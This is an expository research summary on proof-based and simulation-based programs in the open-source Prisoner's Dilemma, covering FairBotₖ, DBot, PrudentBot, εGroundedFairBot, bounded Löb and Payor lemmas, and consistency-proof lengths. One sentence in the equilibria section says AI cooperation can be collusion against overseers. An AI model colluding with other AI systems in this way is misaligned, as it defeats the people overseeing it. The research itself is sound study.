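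Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry to work out how FairBotₖ and CupodBotₖ act against each other. Their system has an axiom that one of the action symbols C and D stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping C and D throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length. The swap also turns FairBotₖ into CupodBotₖ, so the two programs must take opposite actions against each other. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBotₖ cooperates. The result holds for every k, but the argument needs a system that treats the two symbols alike.

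The work also corrected a claim by Critch, Dennis and Russell that an agent called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Let p mean that DIMCID defects and q that its opponent defects. With unbounded proof search, p ↔ □(p ∨ q). Substituting ⊤ for p on the right gives the fixed point ⊤, so DIMCID defects against everyone. The bounded Löb theorem gives the same result for large k.

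An earlier workshop paper from the same project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), describes an automated pipeline in which AI agents turn a user's ordinary-language description of a strategy into a program and try to prove in Lean how it plays against the other programs. The researchers had already proved all 45 outcomes for nine programs by hand, and the pipeline proved 40 of them without help.

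Duclaux and colleagues then used the outcomes to study which programs players would choose from a set of eight. The equilibria fall into three groups, in which both players cooperate with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, each player chooses FairBot with probability at least 1/9. They also simulated 1,000 populations in which programs with higher payoffs spread, and all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. The researchers are interested in these results partly because cooperation between AI systems can be collusion against the people who oversee them. When programs received only partial information about each other, more cautious programs generally needed more information to cooperate.

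### Proving that a search fails

The nine unsettled matches all involve an agent that has to prove that some search finds nothing. For example, DBot simulates its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent did. FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBotₖ. FairBotₖ cooperates in return only if it can prove within k symbols that a search of k symbols fails.

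Such a proof doesn't always fit within the bound. AntiBot searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The sentence "AntiBot defects against itself" satisfies the same equation as Gₖ, so AntiBot does defect, but every proof of this has more than k symbols.

The outcome of the match between FairBotₖ and DBot depends on how long a proof of consistency up to a limit must be. Let Con(n) be ¬□ₙ⊥, the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. PA can prove Con(n) for each particular n by checking all the candidates. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least nᵋ symbols for some ε > 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough. If the proof FairBotₖ needs fits within FairBotₖ's limit, both programs cooperate.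 If it doesn't, FairBotₖ defects and exploits DBot. The calculations with eight programs assume that such proofs don't fit. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the simulated populations reached full cooperation.

In the unbounded theory, PrudentBot uses PA+1 to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded PrudentBot that uses the same system and the same limit k for both of its conditions. Whether it cooperates with FairBotₖ or with itself also depends on the length of consistency proofs.

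A higher limit for the second condition can replace PA+1. Let K be large enough for PA to check every candidate proof of at most k symbols. Either none of these proofs shows that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can prove this within K symbols, or one of them does, and PA is inconsistent and can prove anything within K symbols. In both cases, a proof of at most K symbols shows that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot. PA can prove this for all k at once, so FairBotₖ can find a short proof that PrudentBot's second condition holds. The match then reduces to the one between two FairBots, and both agents cooperate for large k.

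### Payor's lemma with a limit

Condition 3 accounts for most of the Lean code, and Payor's lemma doesn't need it. We can add limits to the lemma as follows. Let j be a limit that depends on k and is smaller than k by at least a suitable multiple of lg k. Suppose PA proves, for all k,

□ₖ(□ⱼx(k) → x(k)) → x(k).

If x(k) has a proof of at most j symbols, a few more lines turn it into a proof of □ⱼx(k) → x(k) with at most k symbols. By the assumption, x(k) follows. So PA proves □ⱼx(k) → x(k) for all large k. This proof has a fixed length, so for any particular large k, we can specialize it to a proof of □ⱼx(k) → x(k) with at most k symbols. By the assumption again, PA proves x(k).

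However, agents built on this version may no longer be unexploitable. Suppose such an agent plays DefectBot, and let E mean that both cooperate. The agent cooperates if it can prove □ⱼE → E within k symbols. PA refutes E, so this amounts to proving ¬□ⱼE. The second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof when proof length is unbounded, but PA does prove the bounded statement, so the agent cooperates if that proof fits within k symbols. It fits if j is very small compared with k, and DefectBot then exploits the agent. If j is close to k, whether it fits depends on the same open question about consistency proofs.

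### Simulating the opponent instead

Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that programs sometimes act without simulating their opponents, so that two programs don't simulate each other forever. His εGroundedFairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies play, the chain of simulations ends after 1/ε runs on average, or 20 runs if ε = 0.05. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the move of the one after it, so they all cooperate.

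With the payoffs we used for the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets an expected payoff of

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is less than 2/3, the opponent does best by always cooperating, so two copies of εGroundedFairBot form a program equilibrium. The program needs no proof search, and its response depends only on how the opponent behaves. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore consider simulation more practical than proof. This is reasonable, since FairBotₖ has to go through every proof of at most k symbols before it defects. Duclaux and colleagues establish what their proof-based programs do without running them, because the searches would take too long.

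Simulation has drawbacks of its own. DefectBot exploits εGroundedFairBot with probability ε, whereas nothing exploits FairBotₖ. A forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, points out that εGroundedFairBot can also take a long time to run. With three players, if each program simulates both of the others, every run starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average. For ε < 1/2 this is more than one, so the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers. Their programs can then achieve all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's general result. The three researchers proved that simulation without shared randomness cannot achieve all of them.

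The two methods also handle failed searches differently. DBot determines that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot by running FairBotₖ's search to its end, however long that takes. FairBotₖ would need a short proof of the same fact. But FairBotₖ can prove that its copy cooperates without repeating the copy's search.

### Is there a bounded fixed-point theorem?

Critch suggested in 2016 that all the theorems of GL might have bounded versions, but proved one only for Löb's theorem. Duclaux and colleagues analyse each match separately and don't give a bounded version of the modal fixed-point theorem either.

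The Gödel equation shows what such a theorem would have to handle. When proof search is unbounded, the Gödel sentence is equivalent to consistency. For any particular k, PA proves both Gₖ and Con(k), so their equivalence is trivial. The interesting question is what PA can prove about all k at once.

If a contradiction has a proof somewhat shorter than k, we can extend it to a proof of Gₖ with at most k symbols, and Gₖ is false. Conversely, suppose Gₖ is false. Then Gₖ has a proof of at most k symbols, and by condition 3, PA can verify this in e(k) symbols. But the proof of Gₖ also leads to a proof of ¬□ₖGₖ, so PA proves a contradiction in slightly more than e(k) + k symbols. PA can carry out both arguments, so for all large k it proves

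Con(m) → Gₖ → Con(n),

where m is slightly more than e(k) + k and n is slightly less than k. The single equivalence in GL has become two implications with different limits. With the polynomial bound from the Lean proof, m can be as large as about k¹⁶. Nested boxes would require further uses of condition 3, so a general theorem would have to keep track of how far apart the limits move.
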